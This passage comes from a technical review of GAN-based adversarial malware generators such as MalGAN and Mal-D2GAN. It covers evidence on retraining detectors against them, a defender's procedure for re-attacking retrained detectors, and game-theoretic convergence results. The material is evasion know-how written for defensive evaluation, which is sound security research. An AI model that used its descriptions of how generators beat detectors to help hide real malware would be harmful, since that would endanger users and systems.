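Before retraining, MalGuise succeeded against 12.9% of the malware on average. After retraining with altered versions of the newer malware, it succeeded against 5.1%, and detection of unaltered malware stayed almost the same, at 70.0% compared with 70.3%. In another version, Li and colleagues also replaced the older training malware with altered copies. This lowered the attack's success rate further, to 3.2%, but also lowered detection of unaltered malware to 31.3%, which is a strong reason to add adversarial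 examples to the original malware rather than replace it.

### What the retrained detector has learned

Hu and Tan point out that the weights of MalGAN's generator determine the distribution of its adversarial examples. If the generator is frozen, the altered malware in the training and test sets comes from the same distribution, even when the two sets share no malware. A high detection rate then shows that the detector can recognise this generator's additions in malware it has not seen before, but not that it can recognise other additions.

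For example, suppose a generator adds features 2 and 4 to every sample, and few benign programs have both. The retrained detector can learn to flag every program with that pair. It will then catch all of the frozen generator's output, including output made from new malware, with few false alarms. But a generator that adds features 2 and 5 may still evade it. Hu and Tan's retrained random forest detected 100% of the examples the frozen generator made from both the training and the test malware.

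A detector retrained once is still useful against altered malware already in circulation, since those files don't change. But if it misses a third of the examples from the generator it trained on, as LSGAN-AT's did, there is little reason to expect it to withstand a generator trained specifically against it.

Training on one attack can give little protection against another. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, trained a detector on examples from a gradient-based attack. That attack's evasion rate fell from 100% to 7.8%, but MalGAN's fell only from 77.1% to 62.5%. The study used just 398 Android apps, about 50 of them test malware, so the exact figures are uncertain. After Li and colleagues retrained a detector against MalGuise, PGD still succeeded against it on every sample.

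A retrained detector can also fail against the same attack method if the attacker runs it again on the new detector. Jurečková and colleagues reran their file-editing attack this way and report evasion rates as high as 90% among ordinary and once-retrained detectors.

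## Retraining the generator against the updated detector

Hu and Tan also tested what happens when the attacker responds to retraining. They cite a 2016 comparison of defences by Xinyun Chen, Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, which concluded that retraining is very effective, even against repeated attacks. Hu and Tan's experiment with MalGAN gave the opposite result.

### MalGAN's ten rounds

Hu and Tan used a random forest for this test because it had performed well on unaltered programs. They retrained it on MalGAN's adversarial examples, and it then detected 100% of them. When they retrained MalGAN against the new forest, detection fell to 0% on both the training and the test malware within one epoch. The first attack had taken about 40 epochs. Hu and Tan alternated the two steps ten times and report the same results each time.

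MalGAN's training steps are the same as before, but the updated forest gives different verdicts. At the start of a retraining, it flags all the altered malware and passes most benign programs, so its verdicts mostly match the true labels. The substitute detector therefore learns to distinguish the generator's output from benign programs, much like the discriminator in an ordinary generative adversarial network. Its gradients push the generator towards additions that make malware look more benign. Once some altered samples get past the forest, the substitute learns from their "benign" verdicts too, as in the first attack. A single epoch has enough generator updates for this to happen. If Hu and Tan used their shared training data, there are about 250 updates per epoch, from about 32,000 malware samples in batches of 128.

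The speed of retraining MalGAN is central to Hu and Tan's wider argument. A vendor has to collect and label adversarial examples before it can retrain its detector, and the altered malware spreads in the meantime. When the vendor releases the update, malware authors can get a copy and retrain MalGAN at once. Hu and Tan conclude that machine-learning detectors can hardly work under these conditions.

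This argument is strongest for detectors that run on customers' computers, where an attacker can collect verdicts without the vendor noticing. A vendor that keeps the detector on its own servers can limit queries and might notice 32,000 submissions of altered malware. The vendor can also run MalGAN itself, before adversarial examples appear, and complete several rounds of retraining before release. But if detection still falls to 0% after ten rounds, doing them in private would not help much.

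Hu and Tan describe the experiment briefly and omit details needed to interpret it. They tested only the random forest, although their first attack covered six detectors. They give no false-positive rate for the retrained forests and no detection rate on unaltered malware. The retrained forests are unlikely to have detected 100% of the altered malware by flagging almost everything, because the retrained generator could not then have brought detection down to 0%. A smaller rise in false alarms is quite possible, and it could grow over ten rounds as more benign-looking malware enters the training data.

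It is also unclear whether Hu and Tan trained each new forest on the adversarial examples from all earlier rounds or only on the latest ones. If they used only the latest, the generator could return in the third round to the additions it had used in the first, because the forest no longer had examples of them. Ten rounds would then provide little more evidence than two. The result would be much stronger if they used all the examples, because the generator would have had to find additions that worked ten times against a forest trained on everything it had tried before.

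Hu and Tan do not specify whether the generator kept its old weights, though the short training time suggests that it did. They also do not report repeated runs with different random starting weights. Still, the experiment shows that a detector can catch every example from one version of a generator and none from the next.

### Three generators against five detectors

Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on 20,000 programs, 70% of them malware. They compared their generator, Mal-D2GAN, which has a second detector, with MalGAN and Mal-LSGAN. Mal-LSGAN is an earlier generator from the team behind LSGAN-AT and also uses a least-squares loss. The five detectors were a random forest, a decision tree, AdaBoost, gradient boosting and k-nearest neighbours. AdaBoost and gradient boosting combine many simple models, usually small trees, each of which concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones.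 K-nearest neighbours gives a program the label of the most similar programs in the training data.

Each retrained detector caught 100% of the adversarial examples. Hoang and colleagues then retrained the generators. The table gives detection rates for altered test malware in the first attack and for altered malware after the generators were retrained.

| Detector | Mal-D2GAN, first | Mal-D2GAN, retrained | MalGAN, first | MalGAN, retrained | Mal-LSGAN, first | Mal-LSGAN, retrained |
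|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.38% | 0.29% | 31.80% | 16.96% | 20.59% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 0.10% | 0.88% | 6.33% | 36.90% | 1.20% | 20.07% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.93% | 20.72% | 13.99% | 14.37% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.18% | 0.00% | 51.33% | 43.61% | 14.07% | 100% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.16% | 14.66% | 61.31% | 87.29% | 0.95% | 11.14% |

The results for Mal-D2GAN largely confirm what Hu and Tan found, using different data and more detectors. Four of the five retrained detectors caught less than 1% of the new altered malware. K-nearest neighbours caught 14.66%, perhaps because it stores the old adversarial examples and flags new ones that resemble them. This explanation is uncertain, because Mal-LSGAN had its best result against k-nearest neighbours.

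Retraining the detector looks more useful against the other two generators, MalGAN and Mal-LSGAN. After these generators were retrained, detectors still caught 17% to 87% of MalGAN's altered malware and 11% to 100% of Mal-LSGAN's. Either the detectors had become harder to evade or the attackers were weak, and there are several reasons to suspect the latter.

MalGAN's first attack was far weaker here than in 2017, when a random forest caught less than 1% of its altered malware. The retrained generator evaded the random forest and gradient boosting more often than in the first attack, so retraining those two detectors brought no lasting benefit, even against a weak attacker. For k-nearest neighbours, detection rose from 61.31% to 87.29%, and retraining the detector can account for at most that 26-point rise.

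Hoang and colleagues trained the generators for 20 epochs and retrained them for 5, while the original MalGAN needed about 40 to converge. Their training set was also smaller. Twenty epochs with 11,200 malware samples each come to 224,000 altered samples, about a sixth of the 1.3 million that MalGAN went through in 2017. Five epochs of retraining come to 56,000, which is more than Hu and Tan's single epoch. The retraining may therefore have been long enough for a well-trained generator, but these generators may not have finished learning the first time. Hoang and colleagues do not report how detection changed from epoch to epoch, so it may still have been falling when they stopped.

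By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the losses of both MalGAN and their own generator levelled off after 20 epochs. But Bui and colleagues warn in *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Analysis* (2025) that a GAN's loss follows no consistent pattern during training and can't be used to tell when training is finished. A steady loss only means that the generator and the substitute have stopped changing much relative to each other, so the black-box detector may still be catching a lot of altered malware. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs.

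Mal-LSGAN's problem may be different. According to *Mal LSGAN An Effective Adversarial Malware Example Generation Model (Seminar 7.2)* (2024), a set of course notes on the original study, its designers trained it for 200 epochs on a much smaller collection of about 2,700 malware samples. With 40% of those set aside for the generator, that comes to about 219,000 altered samples, almost the same as in the later test. The notes report that even then Mal-LSGAN had little success against random forests, so more training might not have been enough.

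The two results of exactly 100% suggest that Mal-LSGAN's retraining stalled. MalGAN's loss changes with the substitute's sum at a rate of 1 − D, and the least-squares loss at a rate of D²(1 − D). If D is 0.999, both rates are about 0.001, and the generator hardly learns. Every re-attack on a successfully retrained detector starts close to this situation, because the detector flags all the generator's output. If the substitute learns to give that output a D near 1 before the generator finds additions that evade the detector, training can stall at 100% detection even though such additions exist. Bui and colleagues list vanishing gradients among the common failures of generative adversarial networks.

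In Mal-LSGAN's first attack, a random forest, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network each caught between 19.71% and 21.03% of the altered test malware. These detectors work in very different ways, and their detection rates against MalGAN ranged from 0.43% to 37.15%. The near-identical rates against Mal-LSGAN suggest that it may have failed on the same fifth of the malware with every detector.

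Each generator faced detectors retrained on its own output, so the table covers 15 different retrained detectors. The random forest that caught all of Mal-LSGAN's new malware had never trained on Mal-D2GAN's, and Mal-D2GAN might have evaded it easily. To compare the generators fairly, Hoang and colleagues would have had to retrain all three against the same updated detectors. They retrained only tree-based detectors and k-nearest neighbours, leaving logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks for future work. Like Hu and Tan, they give no false-positive rates.

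The number of rounds is uncertain too. Hoang and colleagues mention 5 epochs of retraining, retraining the detector 5 times, and 5 rounds for Mal-LSGAN. The final figures could therefore come from a long exchange between attacker and detector or from a single response by the attacker.

A low detection rate after a re-attack is more conclusive than a high one. Mal-D2GAN's 0.29% detection rate proves that some additions get past that random forest, at least as feature vectors. Mal-LSGAN's 100% only means that one attacker, with a certain amount of training, didn't find any.

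### AAGAN on Android

Trung, Khoa and colleagues (2024), in *AAGAN*, use a generative adversarial network to produce adversarial Android malware automatically. In experiments on real-world data, AAGAN's examples changed the verdicts of leading detectors in 99% of cases. Trung and colleagues then alternated between retraining their detection system and generating new examples. After five retrainings, AAGAN still evaded the system 89% of the time, a result they found surprising.

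If the two rates measure the same thing, the share of altered malware that the detector caught rose from 1% to 11%. This is a better result for the defender than Hu and Tan's, but a small gain from five retrainings. The rise could be due to the generator's later training going less well than its first, rather than to a better detector. Training new generators from scratch against the final detector would help to distinguish between these explanations.

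### A procedure for repeating the attack

The differences between these studies come partly from how hard each attacker tried. A defender who wants to know whether a retrained detector is harder to evade can use the following procedure:

1. Fix the updated detector and its threshold. Record its false-positive rate and its detection rate on unaltered malware.
2. Give the attacker programs that the detector did not train on, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
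3. Run the whole attack against the old detector. If detection stays well above zero there, improve the attack before going on.
4. Measure how much of the frozen generator's output the updated detector catches.
5. Retrain the generator from its old weights (a warm start) and, separately, from new random weights (a fresh start).
6. Repeat both starts with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights, the noise and the order of the training data.
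7. After every epoch, submit altered validation malware to the updated detector. Continue until the evasion rate has stopped rising.
8. Keep the generator with the highest evasion rate on the validation malware, and measure it once on the test malware.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 with at least one other generator, and try an attack that uses no generator at all.

Step 3 would have shown that Hoang and colleagues' MalGAN was too weak against the original detectors to be a good test of the retrained ones.

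A warm start is usually faster, as MalGAN's single epoch of retraining suggests, and is closest to what an attacker with a working generator would do first. However, the generator then begins with the additions the detector has just learned to catch, where gradients can vanish. A fresh start avoids this but needs the full training time. Another option is to keep the generator and reset only the substitute, since the old substitute imitates a detector that is no longer in use. If the starts give different detection rates, the lowest is the one that matters for security.

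Several seeds are necessary because the training is unstable. Bui and colleagues explain that the two networks are trained toward conflicting objectives, so a small change in one can cause large changes in the other, and one unstable period often leads to another. An attacker can run the training many times and keep the best generator. If 30% of runs find a way past the detector, a defender who runs the training once will miss the weakness 70% of the time, while one who does five independent runs will miss it only 17% of the time. The defender should report the best run as well as the average. Choosing the best run on validation malware, as in step 8, keeps lucky results on the test malware from exaggerating the attack.

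How long to train the generator depends on the data. A defender could stop after 20 epochs without improvement and let one run go on much longer as a check. Keeping the best epoch, as Hu and Tan did, protects against a generator that gets worse towards the end. The measurement in step 7 has to use the finished binary vectors and the real detector, because the substitute's scores on the smooth stand-in can make the attack look far more successful. Reporting the number of queries the attack needed is also useful, because an attack that takes 30,000 queries is a different threat from one that takes a million.

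Measuring evasion rates separately for each attack can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose one generator evades the detector with 40% of the test malware and another with 45%. If they succeed on no samples in common, an attacker with both can hide 85% of the malware, and the detector catches 15% instead of the 60% or 55% measured in the separate tests. The defender should therefore count a sample as detected only if the detector catches every altered version of it.

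### Signs of a failed attacker

Podschwadt and Takabi provide the clearest examples of a misleading MalGAN result. They tested MalGAN on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and the small set of 398 apps they call APDS. They also ran the gradient-based attack of Grosse and colleagues, limited to 25 added features. The table gives the evasion rates and, for comparison, the share of malware the detector missed without any attack.

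| Detector | No attack | Gradient-based attack | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, ordinary network | 5.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| APDS, ordinary network | 11.7% | 100% | 77.1% |
| APDS, three networks combined | 8.7% | 100% | 12.5% |
| APDS, adversarially trained network | 2.7% | 27.5% | 62.5% |

On Drebin, MalGAN made the malware easier to detect. The detector missed 5.6% of the original samples but none of the altered ones. A defender who tested only against MalGAN could have reported perfect robustness, even though the gradient-based attack hid almost a third of the malware. Podschwadt and Takabi trained MalGAN for 100 epochs and kept its best version, so long training alone does not guarantee an effective attack.

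MalGAN may have done poorly because it added so many features. On Drebin, it changed an average of 227 of the 500 features, while the gradient-based attack changed about 2. An app with 227 extra features may look unlike any benign app in the training data. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest larger networks, a penalty on changes or a more stable training method. They appear to have trained MalGAN against a separate network, while the gradient-based attack had full access to its target. That would have put MalGAN at a disadvantage, which is a reason to train the generator against the exact detector under test.

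The combined networks would have misled a defender even more. Combining three networks lowered MalGAN's evasion rate from 77.1% to 12.5%, but the gradient-based attack still succeeded on every sample. Against the adversarially trained network, MalGAN was instead the stronger attack by 35 percentage points, so neither attack could replace the other. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few test samples.

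A defender can also watch for signs that the generator is training poorly. If the detection rate stays at 100%, the substitute may have become overconfident too early, and lowering its learning rate or restarting training may help the generator improve. If the substitute classifies most of the altered malware as benign but the detector flags it, the substitute is a poor copy of the detector in the region that matters. Hu and Tan saw this when they attacked a random forest with a fixed substitute. The defender can also compare the generator with baselines that add features at random or add the ones most common in benign software, which takes little compute. If the trained generator does no better than these baselines, it has learned nothing useful.

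A generator can also evade the original detector with examples that are too similar to test a retrained one well. In *Generating Evasive Malware using Generative Adversarial Network*, which attacked the Drebin detector, the generator reached a high evasion rate with a reasonable number of added features, but the features lacked diversity. Bui and colleagues call the general problem mode collapse, in which different inputs lead to identical outputs. They consider complete collapse rare and partial collapse common. A retrained detector can easily reach 100% detection against a generator with this problem.

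To check how varied the generator's additions are, the defender can run each malware sample through it 20 times with different noise and count the distinct sets of added features. The defender can also compare the additions across samples and across seeds. If the generator adds the same few features with every seed, the detector may have only one weak spot, or the training may favour one easy solution. The defender can find out which by forbidding those features and retraining the generator.

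## When repeated rounds can be expected to settle

The retraining cycle is a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender trains the best detector for the attacker's last batch of altered malware, and the attacker then looks for the best features to add against that detector. Game theorists call each move a best response. The game has settled when it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own move.

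If the detector relies on features that malware can easily copy from benign software, repeated rounds of attack and retraining may settle on a detector that misses most altered malware and that further retraining cannot improve.

### The objective behind the cycle

Ideally, the defender would take the attacker's answer into account from the start, by solving

min over θ of [ Σ over benign x of L(θ, x, benign) + Σ over malware x of max over x̄ in S(x) of L(θ, x̄, malware) ].

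As before, θ stands for the detector's parameters, L for its loss and S(x) for the vectors available to the attacker. The loss on benign programs has no inner maximum because, as Al-Dujaili and colleagues point out, their developers have no reason to want them flagged as malware.

In this min-max objective, the defender chooses θ knowing that the attacker will respond to it, whereas in each retraining round the defender responds to additions that the attacker chose against the previous detector. Repeating the rounds is meant to bring the detector closer to the min-max solution, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

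Al-Dujaili and colleagues stay closer to the objective by attacking the current network for each small batch of training data and then adjusting its weights slightly. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the worst version of each sample, a small step that lowers the loss on those versions also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't cover retraining the detector completely on a fixed batch, because the worst versions change as the detector does.

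### RAD and its bound

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, gave a version of the cycle that does come with a guarantee. They are the researchers whose comparison of defences Hu and Tan cite. Their algorithm, RAD (short for "retraining with adversarial examples"), works with any type of detector. It also needs an attacker, which they write as a function O(β, x). Given a detector with parameters β and a malware vector x, O returns the altered vector that the attacker would use. RAD repeats these steps:

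1. Train the detector on the original data and all the altered vectors collected so far.
2. Compute the attacker's answer O(β, x) for every malware sample x in the training data.
3. Add each answer to the list N(x) of versions of that sample, unless the list already contains it.
4. Stop if no list has grown. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

RAD must eventually stop when features are binary, because each malware sample has a finite number of versions, the lists never shrink, and every round except the last adds at least one version to a list.

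The guarantee compares two quantities. The adversarial risk A(β) is the detector's loss when every malware sample arrives in the version that the attacker would choose:

A(β) = Σ over benign x of l(x, benign) + Σ over malware x of l(O(β, x), malware) + penalty.

The penalty is the usual one for large weights. If the attacker always picks the version with the highest loss, minimising A(β) is the min-max problem with this penalty added. The training loss T(β) in the last round covers the same benign programs and every stored version of the malware, including the originals:

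T(β) = Σ over benign x of l(x, benign) + Σ over malware x of Σ over v in N(x) of l(v, malware) + penalty.

RAD stops only when each list already contains the attacker's answer to the final detector, β̄. Every term of A(β̄) therefore also appears in T(β̄). The other terms of T(β̄) can't be negative, so A(β̄) is at most T(β̄). The best achievable adversarial risk, A*, can't be higher than the risk of this particular detector, which gives

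A* ≤ A(β̄) ≤ T(β̄).

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen state the result as a bound on A*, but the second inequality is more useful in practice because it concerns the detector the defender has. For example, if the final detector misclassifies three vectors in the accumulated training set, the attacker can hide at most three of the training malware samples from it.

The bound is not very informative if the final training loss is high. RAD can stop while the attacker is still succeeding. If one version of the malware has the same vector as a common benign program, the detector may keep classifying it as benign, and the attacker will keep choosing it. RAD then stops because the vector is already on the list. The bound also covers only the training malware, so the defender still has to measure evasion on new samples.

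In experiments with spam filters and handwritten digits, RAD stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On a spam problem with 30 binary features, it did nearly as well as an exact method that could not handle many more features. The attackers in these experiments were penalized for every change and left a sample alone when the penalty outweighed the benefit of evasion. MalGAN's generator has no penalty for adding features, so this limit does not apply to it.

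### What the guarantee requires

The attacker in RAD has to find the best possible evasion. If it finds only a fairly good one, the bound doesn't cover a real attacker who finds a better one. Li and Vorobeychik's later study of binary features, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), notes that finding the best evasion is NP-hard even for a linear detector, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

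The substitute is a search that picks features at random and changes each one if this helps the attacker. It restarts from many random points and keeps the best result. The guarantee then holds with a margin that depends on how often the search misses the best answer. With 1,000 malware samples and a miss rate of 1%, the margin is about 19 samples at 95% confidence. So if the training loss allows for three successful evasions, the real number could be about 22. To calculate the margin, a defender must know the miss rate, which is hard to estimate for a generator.

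The attacker's best answer also has to be unique. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's attacker weighs looking benign against a penalty for making changes, so two answers can be equally good for the attacker even though one harms the defender more. The list might contain the less harmful answer while a real attacker uses the other. This matters less in the min-max problem, where tied answers cause the defender the same loss by definition.

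Finally, the defender must keep adversarial examples in the training loss at full weight. If the attacker's current response is missing, or counts for only a tenth of its usual weight, the step from A(β̄) to T(β̄) fails. The original malware must stay too, because leaving a sample unaltered is one of the attacker's options. Li and Vorobeychik warn that replacing original samples with adversarial ones loses the guarantee.

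Accumulating altered samples over repeated rounds conflicts with the advice to limit the share of adversarial examples in the training data. After 20 rounds, the data could include 20 altered versions of each malware sample, and the detector might flag too many benign programs. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen saw no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered data, but they tested on spam and digits, where accuracy may suffer less than it would with malware. A defender can give the benign programs extra weight. This only increases T(β̄), so the inequality still holds, but the bound becomes looser.

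### Why a generator is only an approximate attacker

RAD calls for the best additions to each malware sample. MalGAN instead trains one set of generator weights to do well on average over all samples and noise. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat et al., 2018) studied an extreme case of this for images, where the attacker applies a single alteration to the whole dataset. An attacker who can alter each image differently could also use that same alteration on all of them, so the single alteration can never be stronger than the best attack on each image. MalGAN's generator falls between the two because it can produce different additions for different samples, but must produce them all with the same network.

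MalGAN's generator can reach a low average loss while some samples are still detected. The loss is the average of log D, where D is the substitute detector's estimate of the probability that a sample is malware. Lowering D from 0.9 to 0.09 for one sample reduces its log D by 2.3 and probably gets it past the detector. Lowering D from 0.1 to 0.01 for another sample reduces log D by the same amount, but that sample was already evading detection. Training can therefore reduce the loss mainly through easy samples and leave a few hard ones detected, even if adding certain features would hide them.

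A weak generator can also make the cycle appear to have settled. If the generator finds nothing new, RAD's stopping rule applies even if evading versions exist. The bound then applies only to this generator's outputs. More generally, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) show in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* how to learn a detector that withstands an imperfect attacker whose method stays the same, but warn that its error rate may be much higher if the attacker adapts or a different one appears.

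A larger or better-trained generator might come close to the ideal attacker. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes experiments in which an attack network and a classifier trained against each other, much as in a generative adversarial network. Because the classification data had only two dimensions, the learned attack could be compared with the theoretical best one. With 160 binary features and a detector that gives no gradients, a defender usually can't make that comparison.

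### An example with four features

Suppose a malware sample has the vector 1000. The attacker can add any combination of the other three features, so the sample has 2³ = 8 versions, counting the original: 1000, 1100, 1010, 1001, 1110, 1101, 1011 and 1111.

Now suppose the detector memorises, flagging only the versions in its training data. The table compares two defenders who use this detector, one who keeps every version and one who keeps only the original and the latest.

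| Round | Flagged if the defender keeps everything | Attacker's answer | Flagged if the defender keeps only the latest | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1100 | 1000 | 1100 |
| 2 | 1000, 1100 | 1010 | 1000, 1100 | 1010 |
| 3 | 1000, 1100, 1010 | 1001 | 1000, 1010 | 1100 |
| 4 | 4 versions | 1110 | 1000, 1100 | 1010 |
| 5 | 5 versions | 1101 | 1000, 1010 | 1100 |
| 6 | 6 versions | 1011 | 1000, 1100 | 1010 |
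| 7 | 7 versions | 1111 | 1000, 1010 | 1100 |
| 8 | all 8 versions | none | 1000, 1100 | 1010 |

The defender who keeps all earlier examples finishes in the eighth round, when the attacker has no versions left. Against the other defender, the attacker can alternate between 1100 and 1010 forever. Each retrained detector catches 100% of the latest batch, and the attacker then evades it completely. Hu and Tan's ten rounds with MalGAN showed the same pattern, so it matters whether they kept the earlier examples.

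Memorising works here only because there are so few versions. A program that uses 20 of MalGAN's 160 API functions leaves 140 that the attacker can add, which gives 2^140, or about 1.4 × 10^42, possible versions. RAD's proof that the cycle must stop is therefore useful in practice only if the detector generalises, that is, also flags versions it has never trained on.

In the four-feature example, a detector trained only on the original would catch all eight versions if it flagged every program with the first feature. This detector is monotone, since adding features can't lower its score. But it would also flag every benign program with that feature.

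### How generalising limits the number of rounds

A defender who considers only a limited set of rules can need far fewer examples. Suppose the defender considers 160 rules, each of which flags every program with one particular feature, and one of these rules correctly classifies every program and every altered version. The defender classifies each program by a majority vote of the remaining rules and, once the true label is known, removes the rules that were wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, this removes at least half of the remaining rules, so after at most seven mistakes only the correct rule is left.

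This works because the defender never reuses a rule that has failed once, which in effect keeps a record of every earlier attack. The calculation does not depend on the number of versions of each malware sample.

Montasser and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. They use the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules a detector can use, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some rule in the set is always right. If this number is finite, a defender with access to a perfect attacker can learn a robust detector, and the number of attacks needed depends on the set of rules rather than on the number of altered versions. For detectors that add up weights over 160 binary features, the voting argument gives a limit of 25,600 mistakes, which is far smaller than 10^42.

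A limit of this kind can hold even if the attacker is imperfect. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) shows that if a learner updates after each successful attack, the number of successful attacks can't exceed the number of mistakes the learner could make in the worst case, because each successful attack is a mistake it can learn from.

These limits are hard to apply to a real detector. Voting over all possible weighted sums would take far too much computing power, and Montasser and colleagues say that their own methods may not be easy to implement. The basic limits also assume that some rule makes no mistakes, which is impossible if altered malware can have the same vector as a benign program. And the defender can't use a limit on the total to predict when the last successful attack will come, so another could follow even after ten rounds without one.

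Ordinary adversarial training has no such guarantee. Montasser and colleagues note that no one had proved it produces a detector that can withstand future attacks, even attacks from the method that supplied the training examples.

### Training on all past attacks or only the latest

The idea of keeping old examples goes back to fictitious play, a game theory method that George Brown described in 1951. Each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of only the last one. Pérolat and colleagues applied this to image classifiers by training the defender on the alterations from every earlier round, whereas standard adversarial training uses only those made against the current classifier.

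In full fictitious play, the attacker also has to do well against all past classifiers, and in the end the defender chooses one of them at random for each decision. Pérolat and colleagues avoided storing so many classifiers by training a single one on all the past alterations, which took little space to store because each was a single image.

Pérolat and colleagues tested their classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, against an alteration it had not trained on. It kept much of its accuracy, while standard adversarial training gave no protection. However, the standard method had trained on separate alterations for each image, while the test used one alteration shared by all images. They left out a version that trained on the latest shared alteration because it would have taken too long. The difference may therefore come from the type of attack in the training data as much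 as from keeping old examples.

Research on performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it will later face, gives conditions under which a defender can safely use only the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed a model that repeatedly retrains on the data produced in response to its previous version. They proved that it converges to a single stable point if

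ε < γ / β.

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change, and ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change. After each round, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. If εβ/γ is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the original distance is left after ten rounds.

MalGAN's cycle doesn't meet these conditions. The losses of neural networks don't have the required bowl shape, and random forests have no smooth parameters. The attacker's response can also be abrupt. Against a linear detector, an attacker who can add features without penalty will add any feature whose weight is negative. If retraining moves a weight from −0.001 to 0.001, the attacker stops adding that feature, so a tiny change in the detector causes a large change in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026)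 explains that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails, though the cycle might still settle.

Older data can help in this setting, but so far only slightly. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied related conditions that require a single number to stay below 1. They constructed problems above this limit where retraining on only the latest data fails to converge. Averaging the last two datasets raised the limit to about 1.155, and their proofs gave no higher limit for averaging more.

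### A simple game that never settles

Even simple detectors can fail to settle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a linear classifier that separates two classes. Each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift each feature up or down by at most ε. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker can shift it by at least as much as its average, so that it no longer points to the right class.

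In one of their experiments, most features had an average of 0.01 in the positive class, and the attacker could shift them by 0.02. The exchange for one such feature goes like this:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, because it is higher in the positive class.
2. The attacker shifts it down in the positive class, from 0.01 to −0.01, and up in the negative class.
3. The classifier retrains on the shifted data and gives the feature a negative weight.
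4. The attacker reverses the shift, and the average in the positive class becomes 0.03.
5. The classifier retrains again and returns to a positive weight.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-robust feature can't have a positive weight two rounds in a row, or a negative weight two rounds in a row. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and its weights never converge. Both sides already make the best possible move in each round, so a stronger attacker or longer training wouldn't help.

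The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the classifier is the same and gives no weight to the non-robust features. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each of these features by exactly its average, so the feature looks the same in both classes and doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. An attacker who always uses the largest useful shift overshoots this amount every time.

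Under other assumptions, an equilibrium may not exist. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work by Pinot and colleagues, who found that there is none if both sides have to use fixed strategies and the attacker alters a sample only when doing so would change the verdict.

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with a method that solves the min-max problem directly, by putting the formula for the attacker's best response into the classifier's loss. Their data had one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and 2,000 non-robust features that were individually weak but very informative together. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% under attack. The direct method reached 70% on both, the most the robust feature allows.

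They found a similar but smaller difference when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with alternating training. The size of each update mattered a lot. The two methods did about equally well when the classifier took only one gradient step per round. With two steps, the accuracy of alternating training under attack fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. Smaller updates keep the classifier from adapting as much to an attack that is about to change, which supports the approach of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. A random forest rebuilt in every round is at the opposite extreme from these small updates.

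The theorem doesn't apply directly to addition-only attacks, because it assumes an attacker who can alter both classes and move features in either direction. But the same reversal can occur with malware. Suppose that 60% of benign programs and 20% of malware samples use a certain function. The detector learns to treat the function as a sign of benign software, so the attacker adds it to all the malware. If the defender then replaces the old malware with the altered samples, the function appears in 100% of the malware and becomes a sign of malware. The attacker's best response is to stop adding it, and the next retraining restores the original detector.

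If the defender keeps both batches and they are the same size, 60% of the training malware has the function, the same share as in benign software. The detector then can't use the function on its own to tell malware from benign software, and the attacker gains nothing by adding it. Real features depend on each other and won't balance so neatly, but this case shows how keeping old samples can stop a detector from going back and forth.

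The reversal can't happen with a function that is already more common in malware. If 80% of malware and 30% of benign programs use it, the attacker can only raise the 80%, which makes the function a stronger sign of malware.

Another approach is to change the game so that the attacker's best answer is easier to find. *PAD* (2023) presents a training method that pairs the malware detector with a second detector, which learns to recognise samples outside the normal range of the data, so the attacker has to evade both. If the detectors are smooth, this can give the attacker's problem a single peak that can be reached by following the gradient, and training is then proven to converge. The proof doesn't cover the random forests that Hu and Tan retrained, because they aren't smooth.

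## What experiments with many rounds found

The theory leaves open whether repeated retraining works against a real attacker. Three experiments have tested this on malware detectors by retraining both the detector and the attacker for 3 to 15 rounds. In all three, the detectors became much harder to evade, whereas Hu and Tan found the opposite in their ten rounds with MalGAN.

Two of these three attackers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to favour those with the highest rewards. The rule it learns for choosing the next action is called a policy. The third attacker was a trial-and-error search that records which kinds of change have worked before. All three alter a sample step by step. None was a generative adversarial network like MalGAN, whose generator outputs all its additions at once.

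The attackers in these experiments also had different capability sets from MalGAN's. A capability set is the list of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make to a program without breaking it. MalGAN is assumed to be able to add any combination of 160 features.

### AutoRobust

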